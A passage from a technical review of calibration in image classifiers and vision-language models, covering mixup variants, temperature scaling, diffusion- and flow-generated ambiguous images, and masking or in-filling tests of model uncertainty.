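The choice of α also matters a great deal. Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2023), in *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration*, trained a 34-layer ResNet with different values:

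| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 ECE (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.7 | 3.7 | 73.5 | 13.0 |
| Mixup, α = 0.1 | 95.4 | 2.0 | 76.0 | 3.1 |
| Mixup, α = 0.5 | 95.7 | 6.9 | 77.1 | 8.1 |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 96.0 | 12.3 | 78.1 | 11.9 |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy is highest with α = 1, but that setting more than triples the ECE. Calibration is best with α = 0.1, at some loss of accuracy. Wang and colleagues saw the same dependence on α across four data sets and four network sizes. Mixup lowered the ECE in 14 of 16 cases with α = 0.1, but in only 7 with α = 1.

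### Ensembles and degraded images

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, which usually improves accuracy and calibration. Averaging also lowers confidence. If three networks give "cat" a probability of 0.9 and a fourth gives it 0.1, the average is 0.7. Lowering confidence improves calibration when the individual networks are overconfident, but worsens it when mixup has already made them underconfident.

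Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, measured the combined effect of ensembles and mixup. In ensembles of four networks that shared most of their weights, adding mixup raised the ECE from 1.8% to 6.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 2.8% to 9.7% on CIFAR-100, although accuracy improved on both. With four independently trained networks, the ECE on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.8% to 6.2%. On ImageNet the change was negligible, from 2.0% to 2.1%.

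In their view, mixup conflates ambiguity in the images with uncertainty in the model. Its soft labels train the network to treat images as ambiguous, but most benchmark photographs are clear. A single overconfident network may still benefit, because it has no other way to represent uncertainty. An ensemble already represents it through disagreement among its members.

On images degraded by noise, blur and similar corruptions, mixup instead lowered the ensemble's ECE from 12.9% to 9.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 19.1% to 8.8% on CIFAR-100. Networks become more overconfident as image quality drops, so mixup, which lowers confidence, has more overconfidence to correct.

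Wen and colleagues proposed CAMixup, which applies mixup selectively by class. After each pass through the training data, it compares accuracy with confidence for each class on held-out images, and switches mixup off for classes on which the network is underconfident. It applied mixup to cats and dogs in more than 80% of passes, and to cars and ships in less than 10%. CAMixup cut the ECE of the weight-sharing ensemble on CIFAR-10 from 6.4% to 1.2% while keeping nearly all the gain in accuracy. It was less successful with independently trained networks, whose ECE fell to 1.9%, still above the 0.8% they had without mixup.

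### A theory of when mixup helps

In *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2021) analysed a case simple enough to solve. Two equally common classes form round clouds of points in $p$ dimensions, centred at $\theta$ and $-\theta$, with spread $\sigma$ in every direction. The classifier estimates $\theta$ as $\hat\theta$, the average of $x_i y_i$ over $n$ examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i = \pm 1$, and computes its confidence from the score $2\hat\theta^\top x/\sigma^2$.

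The estimate contains noise, which makes the classifier overconfident. Working through the model shows that, for large $p$ and $n$, the score becomes calibrated if one multiplies it by approximately

$$\frac{\|\theta\|^2}{\|\theta\|^2 + \sigma^2 p/n}$$

Mixup also shrinks the score. With balanced classes, it multiplies $\hat\theta$ by the average of $\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2$, which is 2/3 when α = 1. This is the ideal factor when $\sigma^2 p/n$ is half of $\|\theta\|^2$. If there are far more examples than dimensions, the ideal factor is close to 1, so mixup makes a well-calibrated classifier underconfident.

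Zhang and colleagues prove this more generally in terms of $p/n$, where $p$ is also the number of parameters in this model. When $p/n$ lies in a certain range above zero, mixup lowers the ECE for some Beta distribution of λ. When $p/n$ is close enough to zero, mixup with any fixed Beta distribution raises the ECE, given enough data. In their experiments with simple networks on CIFAR-10, mixup reduced the ECE most in the wider and deeper networks.

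For real networks, parameter count alone does not reliably predict whether training on blended images will improve calibration. Maroñas and colleagues used large networks and still saw calibration worsen, perhaps because the networks for birds and cars were pretrained on ImageNet and were not very overconfident. The amount of overconfidence seems to matter more than the network's size.

The model also gives reason to doubt the value of mixup. Multiplying every score by 2/3 is the same as temperature scaling with $T = 1.5$, so in this simple case a single temperature fitted after training could do everything mixup does.

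### Mixup against temperature scaling

Wang and colleagues therefore compared mixup with ordinary training both before and after temperature scaling. Four data sets, four ResNets and three values of α gave 48 comparisons. Before scaling, mixup had the lower ECE in 29 of them. After scaling, it had the higher ECE in 39, the lower ECE in seven (six of them on CIFAR-100) and the same ECE in two.

Luo and colleagues' 2025 comparison gives a similarly mixed picture, although they took many of its figures from a 2023 paper:

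| Data set and network | Ordinary: ECE before / after scaling (%) | Mixup: ECE before / after scaling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 3.75 / 0.97 | 2.86 / 1.37 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | 3.61 / 0.92 | 6.87 / 1.18 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 13.59 / 2.93 | 8.68 / 2.14 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-101 | 12.94 / 2.63 | 8.92 / 3.69 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.18 / 3.18 | 1.92 / 1.92 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 3.50 / 3.50 | 2.41 / 1.97 |

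Mixup has lower calibration error in five of the six rows before scaling and in three after scaling. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-101, it reduces the error by about a third before scaling, but after scaling the error is larger with mixup than without it.

Other details of training can affect calibration more than mixup does. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, Wang and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 had an ECE of 20.5% and an accuracy of 49%, compared with 3.18% and 64% here. There was therefore far more overconfidence for mixup to remove in their experiments.

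To find out why mixup networks respond less well to temperature scaling, Wang and colleagues separated its ingredients. These are the results for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100:

| Training | ECE after scaling (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.64 | 76.1 |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 3.02 | 79.3 |
| Mixed labels, unblended images | 4.45 | 77.3 |
| Blended images, one-hot labels | 1.93 | 76.7 |

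The soft labels worsened calibration, while blending the images alone improved it. Thulasidasan and colleagues found that blending images without mixing the labels lost the benefit, but they measured ECE without temperature scaling. Soft labels lower a network's overall confidence, which is useful when nothing else does. Temperature scaling also corrects overall confidence, so when it is applied, only the side effects of the soft labels remain. A plausible side effect is that penalising certainty makes the network's confidence on easy and hard images more alike, and a single temperature can't restore the difference.

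Luo and colleagues attribute mixup's failures mainly to unrealistic images. What a network learns about confidence from overlaid photographs may not carry over to real ones, so they blended classes with a diffusion model instead. One of their experiments suggests that the loss function matters too. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50, mixup had an ECE of 8.68% with log-loss and 2.49% with the squared distance between predicted and target probabilities as the loss. After temperature scaling, however, the log-loss version was slightly better, at 2.14%.

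Mixup also has theoretical support. In *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, Chidambaram and Ge (2023) considered overlapping classes, where some images could equally well belong to either of two classes. A network that has memorised its training labels is nearly certain of one class around each such image, and is often wrong. Temperature scaling can flatten these predictions, but only towards equal probabilities for all $k$ classes, whereas the correct probabilities are 0.5 for each of the two classes. The KL divergence between the correct and uniform distributions is $\log(k/2)$, or 1.6 nats for 10 classes and 6.2 for 1,000. They proved that this kind of error grows with the number of classes even at the best possible temperature, whereas a form of mixup keeps it below a constant. That form blends one more image than there are input dimensions, which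 is impractical for photographs, but they conjectured that blending two is enough for real networks.

Their experiments are less convincing than the theorem. With two heavily overlapping clouds of points, the temperature-scaled network had a log-loss of 4.30, against 0.82 for mixup. But always predicting a probability of 0.5 gives a log-loss of 0.69, and a very high temperature would produce that prediction. A well-fitted temperature should have come close to 0.69, so the fitting probably failed. The same problem appears on CIFAR-10 with half of the training labels switched to another class. The scaled network's log-loss was 5.95, while equal probabilities for all ten classes would give 2.30. Mixup beat equal probabilities, with 1.77, but the comparison does not show that it would beat properly fitted temperature scaling.

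### Later variants

Researchers have since tried to keep mixup's accuracy without its underconfidence. RegMixup (2022) keeps the ordinary loss on unaltered images and adds the loss on blends as a second term. RankMixup (2023) also uses the order of the mixing ratios, training the model to be more confident on whichever of two blends has the more dominant main image. This approach relies less on λ being exactly the right probability.

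Wang and colleagues' variant, MIT, removes the soft labels. It blends the same two images twice, with different ratios λ. Assuming the network's output changes linearly with λ, the method uses the two blends to solve for the output the network would give to each original image, then trains those recovered outputs on one-hot labels. On CIFAR-100 with the 110-layer ResNet, different versions of MIT had an ECE of 2.0% to 2.3% after temperature scaling, lower than both ordinary training and mixup. The best of them nearly matched mixup's accuracy.

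Bouniot and colleagues varied how strongly two images are mixed according to how similar they are. They argued that a blend of two very different images is more likely to fall in a region that belongs to neither class, where its label is wrong. They tested this by giving 10,000 blends to a network trained on ordinary images. The less similar the two originals were, the less often the network assigned the blend to either of their classes. Mixing only the more similar half of the pairs gave better calibration than mixing only the less similar half.

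Discarding pairs altogether reduces the variety of the training data, so their method keeps them all and adjusts the mixing strength. It draws λ from a Beta(τ, τ) distribution with

$$\tau = \tau_{\max}\exp\left(-\frac{\bar d - 1}{2\tau_{\mathrm{std}}^2}\right)$$

where $\bar d$ is the squared distance between the two images' internal features, divided by the average for the batch. With their usual settings, $\tau_{\max} = 1$ and $\tau_{\mathrm{std}} = 0.25$, a pair with $\bar d = 0.5$ gets τ ≈ 55, which makes nearly every blend close to 50/50. A pair with $\bar d = 1.5$ gets τ ≈ 0.02, which leaves one image almost untouched.

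They also re-ran the earlier variants, using the official code and recommended settings. For ResNet-101 on CIFAR-100, the results differ sharply from those in Luo and colleagues' comparison:

| Training | 2025 comparison: ECE before / after scaling (%) | Re-run: ECE before / after scaling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.94 / 2.63 | 14.33 / 1.82 |
| Mixup | 8.92 / 3.69 | 5.77 / 2.58 |
| RegMixup | 4.20 / 1.36 | 6.72 / 2.66 |
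| RankMixup | 3.49 / 1.10 | 11.69 / 2.12 |
| MIT | – | 9.55 / 2.39 |
| Similarity-dependent mixing | – | 2.23 / 1.11 |

RegMixup and RankMixup both beat ordinary training after temperature scaling in the 2025 comparison, but neither did in the re-run, and nor did MIT. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-101, plain mixup raised the ECE before scaling in the 2025 comparison but lowered it from 4.30% to 2.20% in the re-run. Similarity-dependent mixing beat ordinary training on all three data sets in the re-run, both before and after scaling. But its inventors ran those experiments, and the other methods' figures show how much such results can change when someone else runs the tests.

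Similarity-dependent mixing improved calibration most on degraded images, as Wen and colleagues' results would suggest. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the ECE was 32% with ordinary training, 18% with mixup and 10% with similarity-dependent mixing.

Mixup may also help when few training images have labels. A common approach is to train a network on the labelled images, use it to label the rest, and train again on everything. Zhang and colleagues found that this sometimes worsens calibration, and that adding mixup consistently improved it. Random mixing has a weakness here because many of the network's own labels are wrong and overconfident. *CalibrateMix* (2025) instead tracks how easily the network learns each image during training and blends easy images with hard ones.

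## Blending classes with diffusion models

Mixup lays a photograph of a cat over a photograph of a dog, whereas a diffusion model can generate one animal that looks partly like each. Luo and colleagues use such generated images in calibration-aware semantic mixing (CSM), which adds them to a classifier's training data and labels each one with a probability for each of its two classes. Networks trained this way were better calibrated on ordinary photographs than networks trained with most of the other methods in the comparison. However, the labels are estimates based on another model, which limits their use for testing calibration.

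### One noise sample, two classes

To train a diffusion model, researchers add varying amounts of random noise to photographs, and a network learns to estimate the noise in each one. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise, then repeatedly estimates the noise and removes part of it until a clean picture remains. A class-conditional model also takes a class label as input, so the same network can generate a picture of a cat or a dog, depending on the label.

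CSM picks two classes and one sample of starting noise, then runs the generator with different labels to make a series of eight images. The first run might use the label for a dog, the last the label for a cat, and those in between a mixture such as 0.6 cat and 0.4 dog. The shared starting noise keeps the layout similar, so one animal gradually turns into the other across the series. One graphics card produced all the images for CIFAR-10 in under four hours.

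*Sphere Encoder 2* (2026) uses the same construction at much higher resolution. It fixes a random starting point and moves between two classes, producing images 512 pixels wide in four steps. The paper uses these interpolations to demonstrate its generator and does not assign them soft labels.

### Why the requested ratio is not the probability

The generator was trained on one-hot labels, not mixed labels such as 60/40, so the resulting picture won't necessarily have a 60% probability of being a cat. In some series, the picture clearly shows a dog for several steps and then changes abruptly. Given a 60/40 label, a generator could even produce a clear cat 60% of the time and a clear dog 40% of the time, in which case none of its images would be ambiguous.

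In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) measured how people and classifiers respond to images that blend a duck and a rabbit. They made the images with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, by blending the numerical representations of "a duck" and "a rabbit", with the rabbit's share ranging from 0.3 to 0.7. Nineteen people saw each of 300 images for half a second and chose one of the two animals. Eight ImageNet classifiers judged the same images.

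At a typical generator setting, people switched from "duck" to "rabbit" at a ratio of 0.48, while the classifiers switched at ratios between 0.40 and 0.46. People's answers also changed much faster than the ratio. A rough calculation from the fitted curve suggests that they answered "rabbit" about one time in eight at a ratio of 0.4 and more than nine times in ten at 0.6.

The speed of the change depended on the guidance scale, a setting that controls how strongly the text influences the picture. Raising it from 2.5 to 5 made people's curve more than 50% steeper, so the same ratio can correspond to different probabilities in the same generator. The curves also pool ten images for each combination of ratio and guidance scale, so an even split between "duck" and "rabbit" could mean that every image was ambiguous, or that half were clear ducks and half clear rabbits.

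### Relabelling with CLIP

Luo and colleagues therefore replaced the requested ratio with an estimate from the finished picture. Let $E(x)$ be the list of numbers that CLIP's image encoder gives for a picture $x$, and let $P_i$ and $P_j$ be the averages of these lists over real images of the two classes. The first step finds how far along the line from $P_j$ to $P_i$ the generated image lies:

$$\lambda_E = \frac{(E(x)-P_j)^\top(P_i-P_j)}{\|P_i-P_j\|^2}$$

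Here 0 corresponds to the average dog and 1 to the average cat. Any difference at right angles to this line, such as a change of background, has no effect. The second step turns the position into a probability:

$$\lambda = \sigma\bigl(s\,(\lambda_E - \tfrac12)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose each of CLIP's lists had only two numbers, with the average cat at (4, 1), the average dog at (0, 1) and the generated image at (3, 2). The image differs from the average dog by (3, 1), and the two averages differ by (4, 0), so $\lambda_E = 12/16 = 0.75$. With $s = 4$, the label is $\sigma(1) = 0.73$ cat and 0.27 dog.

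Luo and colleagues set $s$ to 4.0 for CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet and 2.3 for CIFAR-100, using validation data. The choice makes a large difference to the labels:

| Position $\lambda_E$ | Label with $s = 4$ | Label with $s = 2.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

A generated picture that matches the average cat gets a label of only 0.88 cat, or 0.76 with the CIFAR-100 setting. To reach 0.99 with $s = 4$, it would need a position of 1.65, well beyond the average cat. The relabelling therefore softens the labels of clear images as well as ambiguous ones.

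The formula is a simplified version of one that Luo and colleagues derived from a softmax over the two classes:

$$\lambda = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\Bigl[\|P_i-P_j\|^2\bigl(\lambda_E-\tfrac12\bigr)+\tfrac12\bigl(\|P_i\|^2-\|P_j\|^2\bigr)\Bigr]\right)$$

They treated the distance between the averages and the difference in their lengths as biases of the encoder, so they replaced the distance with a constant and dropped the length difference. But the distance may carry useful information. If CLIP places cats closer to dogs than to trucks, the full formula changes the label more gradually between cat and dog than between cat and truck. With a single $s$, every pair of classes follows the same curve. Peterson and colleagues raised a similar objection to mixup.

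### A loss that does not favour sharp or soft labels

Neighbouring images in a series can look almost identical but have different labels, so a network may be unable to fit both labels. Luo and colleagues asked which label the network would fit better under different loss functions.

Suppose two images have labels of 0.9 and 0.6 cat, but the network can't make its predictions differ by more than 0.15. Minimising the total loss gives these predictions:

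| Loss | Prediction for the 0.9 image | Prediction for the 0.6 image |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.825 | 0.675 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.842 | 0.692 |
| Focal loss | 0.737 | 0.587 |

A network trained with squared error misses both labels by 0.075, because squared error depends only on the size of each miss and is lowest when the two misses are equal. Cross-entropy, the log-loss used in ordinary training, penalises a miss more heavily when the label is close to 0 or 1. A network trained with it therefore fits the sharper label more closely and becomes more confident.

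Focal loss multiplies the log-loss for each class by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the predicted probability, so classes that already have a high probability count for less. The table uses $\gamma = 1$, the case that Luo and colleagues analysed. Here the predictions lean heavily towards the softer label, partly because focal loss does not reproduce soft labels even when nothing constrains the network. For example, a single image labelled 0.9 gets a prediction of about 0.77.

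Cross-entropy's bias is small in this example, at 0.017. It disappears if the network must give both images the same prediction, because squared error and cross-entropy then both lead to a prediction of 0.75. CSM uses cross-entropy for real photographs with one-hot labels and squared error for generated images.

### Calibration on ordinary photographs

Luo and colleagues tested the trained networks on unaltered photographs. RankMixup, the mixup variant that uses the order of the mixing ratios, was among the best of the other methods:

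| Data set and network | Ordinary training: ECE before / after scaling (%) | RankMixup: ECE before / after scaling (%) | CSM: ECE before / after scaling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 3.75 / 0.97 | 2.59 / 0.57 | 0.54 / 0.54 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 13.59 / 2.93 | 3.46 / 1.49 | 1.29 / 1.29 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-101 | 12.94 / 2.63 | 3.49 / 1.10 | 1.46 / 1.46 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.18 / 3.18 | 1.49 / 1.49 | 1.29 / 1.29 |
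| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 9.10 / – | 3.93 / – | 1.32 / – |

CSM has the lowest ECE in every row before temperature scaling. After scaling, its lead over RankMixup on CIFAR-10 is only 0.03 points, and RankMixup is ahead on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-101. On ImageNet, the closest competitor is CALS, with an ECE of 1.46%. CSM also raises ImageNet accuracy from 74.0% to 79.9%.

Many of the differences between the best methods are too small to mean much. The CIFAR test sets had 5,000 images, which gives CIFAR-10 accuracy a standard error of about 0.28 points. Changing the number of generated images per photograph made more difference than some changes of method. On CIFAR-100, the ECE was 2.07% with one generated image, 1.29% with two and 1.74% with three.

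CSM networks also train on more images. With two generated images for each photograph, training took 4.28 hours, compared with 2.63 for ordinary training. Luo and colleagues therefore ran a CIFAR-10 comparison in which every method processed the same number of images. Before temperature scaling, FCL, a loss function for ordinary one-hot data, had an ECE of 0.76%, compared with 0.91% for CSM. After scaling, FCL stayed at 0.76% and CSM fell to 0.41%. FCL was also more accurate, at 95.4% compared with 95.0%. Low calibration error on clear photographs therefore does not require generated images or soft labels.

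CSM did well on two other tests. A network trained with it on CIFAR-10 achieved an AUROC of 0.92 at detecting CIFAR-100 images as unfamiliar, compared with 0.88 for RankMixup. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the least common, CSM cut the ECE from 20.5% to 3.7% and raised accuracy from 70% to 86%. But the generator had presumably learned from the full, balanced data set, which would have given CSM information about the rare classes that the other methods lacked.

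### Which parts of the method matter

Luo and colleagues also changed one part of CSM at a time, using CIFAR-100 and ResNet-50:

| Training images and labels | Loss on those images | Accuracy (%) | ECE before / after scaling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, one-hot labels | Squared error | 79.2 | 10.84 / 2.48 |
| Generated, requested ratios | Squared error | 78.9 | 5.20 / 3.33 |
| Generated, raw CLIP labels | Squared error | 66.6 | 52.78 / – |
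| Generated, relabelled | Cross-entropy | 78.9 | 2.47 / 2.47 |
| Generated, relabelled | Focal loss | 77.7 | 2.43 / 2.16 |
| Generated, relabelled (CSM) | Squared error | 78.8 | 1.29 / 1.29 |
| Mixup | Cross-entropy | 78.5 | 8.68 / 2.14 |
| Mixup | Squared error | 78.9 | 2.49 / 2.49 |

Adding realistic images with one-hot labels gave the best accuracy in this table but only reduced ECE to 10.84%, from 13.59% with ordinary training. Using the requested ratios as labels halved the remaining error, and relabelling brought it down to 1.29%. Relabelling did more than adjust the overall level of confidence, because the network trained on requested ratios still had an ECE of 3.33% after temperature scaling.

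The raw CLIP labels spread probability over all 100 classes. Luo and colleagues blamed the noise this introduces, but the labels were probably also far too flat. With an accuracy of 66.6%, overconfidence could account for at most 33.4 points of ECE, so an ECE of 52.78% means that the network was badly underconfident. CSM avoids this by limiting the label to two classes and tuning $s$.

The benefit of the diffusion images depends on the loss. CSM's ECE was 6.2 points lower than mixup's with cross-entropy, but only 1.2 points lower with squared error. With focal loss the two were nearly equal, because mixup's ECE was already 2.45%. Changing the loss therefore gives a large part of the improvement over standard mixup without a diffusion model.

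Later augmentation methods handle labels differently. In *InstructMixup*, Islam, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) use a generative model to edit parts of a photograph, then blend the edited parts back into it. They keep the photograph's original one-hot label and discard any edit that a pretrained classifier assigns to another class. They report better results than nine other augmentation methods on benchmarks that include calibration. Their method also adds rotation, blur and artificial textures, so these results do not directly contradict the poor result for one-hot labels above. *SCalDA*, another 2026 method, tries to correct generated images whose labels do not match their content, but its main results are for classification accuracy.

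### Are the labels ground truth?

The final label for each mixed image depends on CLIP's features and on $s$, neither of which gives the true probability that the image shows a cat. In a summary for general readers, Luo and colleagues nevertheless say that each image has a "precisely known" ground-truth confidence. The same summary describes a step that corrects these values after generation, which would be unnecessary if they were known.

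Luo and colleagues used validation photographs to choose $s$, which works much like a temperature. When they varied it from 2 to 6 on CIFAR-10, larger values made the trained network more overconfident and smaller ones made it more underconfident. The ECE rose sharply outside a certain range, but temperature scaling reduced it for every value of $s$. CSM networks usually needed no further scaling, partly because they had been trained on labels whose confidence was already adjusted using validation data.

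None of this is a problem for training, because the generated labels only have to be useful for training the network. The evidence for CSM is its calibration on real photographs with their own labels, and it would hold even if every generated label were somewhat wrong.

A test needs more reliable labels, because the model's confidence is judged against them. If a classifier gives 0.6 to an image labelled 0.73, the error could come from the classifier, CLIP or the choice of $s$. Testing a vision-language model that contains CLIP's encoder would be circular, because the target would come from part of the model being tested.

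In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) raised a similar objection to an earlier set of ambiguous digits, whose creators had generated many digits and selected the ambiguous ones using two methods for predicting misclassification. Weiss and colleagues pointed out that such a set can't be used to compare methods for detecting uncertainty fairly, because the selection may make it easier for methods similar to those two and harder for others.

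A blended image used to test calibration needs a target that does not come from the models under test or related models. Several groups have generated ambiguous images specifically for evaluation and obtained their targets in different ways.

### Ambiguous images made for evaluation

Weiss and colleagues call an image truly ambiguous if a perfectly trained observer would give more than one class a probability above zero. They distinguish such images from those on a particular classifier's decision boundary, where the classifier may be undecided only because it was badly trained. To show the difference, they examined the 300 MNIST test digits on which a classifier was least certain and considered only 18 potentially ambiguous.

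They then built AmbiGuess, which generates images of digits and clothing that lie between two classes and gives them probabilistic labels. They used these images to compare 16 methods for detecting inputs on which a classifier might fail. The methods best at detecting ambiguous images did worse on corrupted, invalid and deliberately misleading ones, and vice versa. A test set without ambiguous images would therefore have given a misleading ranking.

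Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated images on classifiers' decision boundaries and had people label them. They steered a diffusion model towards images of digits that one classifier rated equally likely to be, for example, 3 or 7, or that two classifiers labelled differently. After exclusions, they had 116,715 answers from 246 people on 19,943 images. For nearly 80% of the images, at least four fifths of the answers were one of the two intended digits. People disagreed about more than half of the images.

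Before training on these answers, the uncertainty of one classifier, VGG, had a rank correlation of only 0.08 with people's uncertainty, so it would have been a poor substitute for asking people. After training, the correlation on held-out images was 0.74. The set has only about six answers per image, compared with 51 in CIFAR-10H, so it is better suited to comparing models over many images than to judging a model's confidence on a single image.

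Some tests only need images on which a model should be unsure. *Uncertainty-Informed Deep Learning Models Enable High-Confidence Predictions for Digital Histopathology* (2022) used a generative model to make microscope images halfway between two types of lung cancer. The researchers built each artificial slide from 1,000 of these images, gave it a random diagnosis, and added varying numbers of these slides to the training and validation data. They checked whether their uncertainty method would discard the artificial slides. No model could predict a random diagnosis from the images, so the researchers did not need to estimate how similar each image was to either cancer.

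*HumblePRM* (2026) applies the idea to vision-language models and abstention. Its images are photorealistic scenes with a harmless and a dangerous interpretation, such as pills that could be supplements or something dangerous. For each image, another model writes a question asking for practical instructions that would be harmful if the dangerous interpretation were correct. The images come from three generators used in rotation, so a model can't recognise ambiguous images by one generator's style. The images have no target probabilities, so they can show whether a model is cautious but not whether a stated confidence of 0.7 should have been 0.6.

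### Generators with calculable probabilities

A normalizing flow is a generator that turns random numbers into an image through reversible steps. Because the steps are reversible, one can calculate how likely the flow was to produce any given image. Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, trained a separate flow for each class and applied Bayes' rule:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,\pi_y}{\sum_{y'} p(x \mid y')\,\pi_{y'}}$$

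Here $p(x \mid y)$ is the likelihood of image $x$ under the flow for class $y$, and $\pi_y$ is the share of images from that class. If the images come from these flows in those proportions, the result is the correct class probability, with no need for CLIP or human judges.

This lets researchers measure how far a classifier's predictions are from the best achievable ones. Khorasani and colleagues trained networks on generated faces of cats, dogs and wild animals. As the training set grew from 100 to 40,000 images, the average KL divergence from the calculated probabilities fell from 0.160 to 0.026 nats for ResNet-18, but only from 0.131 to 0.117 nats for a vision transformer.

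But the animal faces contain very little ambiguity, and an ideal classifier would get 99.77% of them right. The probabilities also depend on another adjustable number, the smoothing temperature, which Khorasani and colleagues set to 500 for these images. Presumably they divided the log-likelihoods by 500 before applying Bayes' rule. If an image's log-likelihood is 500 nats higher as a cat than as a dog, Bayes' rule gives a probability of nearly 1 that it is a cat, but the division lowers that probability to 73%. The smoothed values are then no longer the exact probabilities for images drawn from the flows. For ImageNet they used a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, and an ideal classifier would get 96.0% of the images right.

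*Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (2021) describes an earlier and more consistent way to add ambiguity. It uses flows in which each class starts from its own simple distribution and all classes share the same reversible transformation. The transformation does not change the lowest achievable error, so one can calculate that error from the simple distributions. Increasing the overlap between these distributions makes the generated images more ambiguous and changes their correct probabilities to match.

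Even exact probabilities apply only to images generated by the flows. Khorasani and colleagues found that their generated animal faces had only 56% to 69% of the pixel-level texture variation of real photographs. As with mixup's blends, a classifier trained on photographs can disagree with the flows' probabilities and still be well calibrated on photographs.

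## Removing evidence from an image by masking and in-filling

Unlike a test based on blending, a test that removes evidence from an image needs no target probability. A researcher takes a photograph that clearly shows the answer to a question, such as "What is the spoon made of?", and makes a copy without the spoon. The researcher then asks a model the same question about both images. The model's confidence in "metal" should be lower for the copy.

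The original photograph serves as a control. If the model answers correctly on the original, an error on the edited copy is unlikely to come from the wording of the question, the quality of the photograph or an inability to recognize spoons.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-UQBench*, measured the share of pairs of original and altered images in which a model's uncertainty rises after the change. Methods that sample several answers give a slightly different result each time, and ties do not count as a rise, so the share expected by chance may not be 50%. To estimate the chance level, they split the answers for each unaltered image into two halves and compared the halves. With image edits such as blur, noise and occlusion, three sampling-based measures exceeded that level in 117 of 168 settings. Not all of the other 51 are failures, since a blurred picture may still show the answer.

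### Covering the object with a mask

The simplest way to remove evidence is to cover the object, such as a spoon, with a plain rectangle. The rectangle shows that something is hidden, and the spoon may still be behind it. An ideal observer would rely on the rest of the scene and on general knowledge, such as the fact that most spoons are metal, so its confidence should fall but not to zero.

Muhamath (2026), in *Evidence-Order Calibration for Selective Visual Reasoning under Progressive Loss of Question-Critical Evidence*, masked objects needed to answer 176 questions about colour, identity, material and shape. A grey rectangle grew in four steps until it covered the whole object. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open VLM, fell from 64% to 36%, while the typical probability it gave to each word of its answer fell only from about 0.73 to 0.57 (converted here from average log-probabilities).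 The gap between accuracy and word probability grew from 9 to 21 points, which suggests that confidence fell too little. The comparison is rough because the probability of a word is not the probability of a whole answer.

Muhamath also placed a mask of the same size elsewhere in the 170 images that had room for one. That mask lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, compared with 28.2 for the mask over the object. The loss therefore came from the missing evidence, not from the grey box itself.

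Within single images, confidence often rose instead of falling as the mask grew. This happened at 307 of the 704 steps, and at least once for 162 of the 176 questions. Some of these rises may be reasonable, because a mask can cover a distracting detail, and the count doesn't account for their size. When the mask was elsewhere in the picture, average confidence barely changed, but confidence within single images still rose at 53% of steps.

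Some models rarely decline to answer even when much of the picture is visibly missing. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), the open VLM LLaVA answered 94% of 300 yes/no questions correctly with the full image and 78% with about three quarters of it blacked out. It never answered "unknown", and without any image it answered "no" every time.

The main drawback of a mask is that it is easy to see. If every masked picture in a data set comes with an unanswerable question, a model can learn to abstain whenever it detects a mask, regardless of the question. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) found this problem in TUBench, an earlier test set that includes tables with blanked-out cells. For the tables, a small classifier trained on a VLM's internal features for the image alone predicted with more than 99% accuracy whether the question was answerable.

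A data set with masks can avoid this flaw. In *UNK-VQA* (2023), researchers blacked out objects or covered them with a patch copied from elsewhere in the photograph. *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (2026) explains that annotators then judged whether each question was still answerable, so some altered images come with answerable questions. He and Chen's image-only classifier reached only 53% accuracy on this set and 58% on its most predictable subset.

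### Filling the gap with background

In-filling replaces the object with plausible background, so the result can pass for an ordinary photograph. The main argument for it, given in *What Do They See?* (2026), a study of driving models, is that models are rarely trained on images with blacked-out regions. When a region is blacked out, a model's output may therefore change because the image is unusual rather than because the object is missing.

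The two methods also call for different answers. "Probably metal" is reasonable when a grey box may be hiding a spoon. The in-filled picture has no spoon, so the model should point out that the question rests on a false assumption. Masking tests whether a model becomes less confident when evidence is visibly missing, while in-filling tests whether it checks for the evidence in the first place.

In-filling allows other shortcuts. A model can recognise edited pictures by slight blur or unnatural texture. It can also learn to detect only whether the object named in the question is present, without estimating how strong the evidence is.

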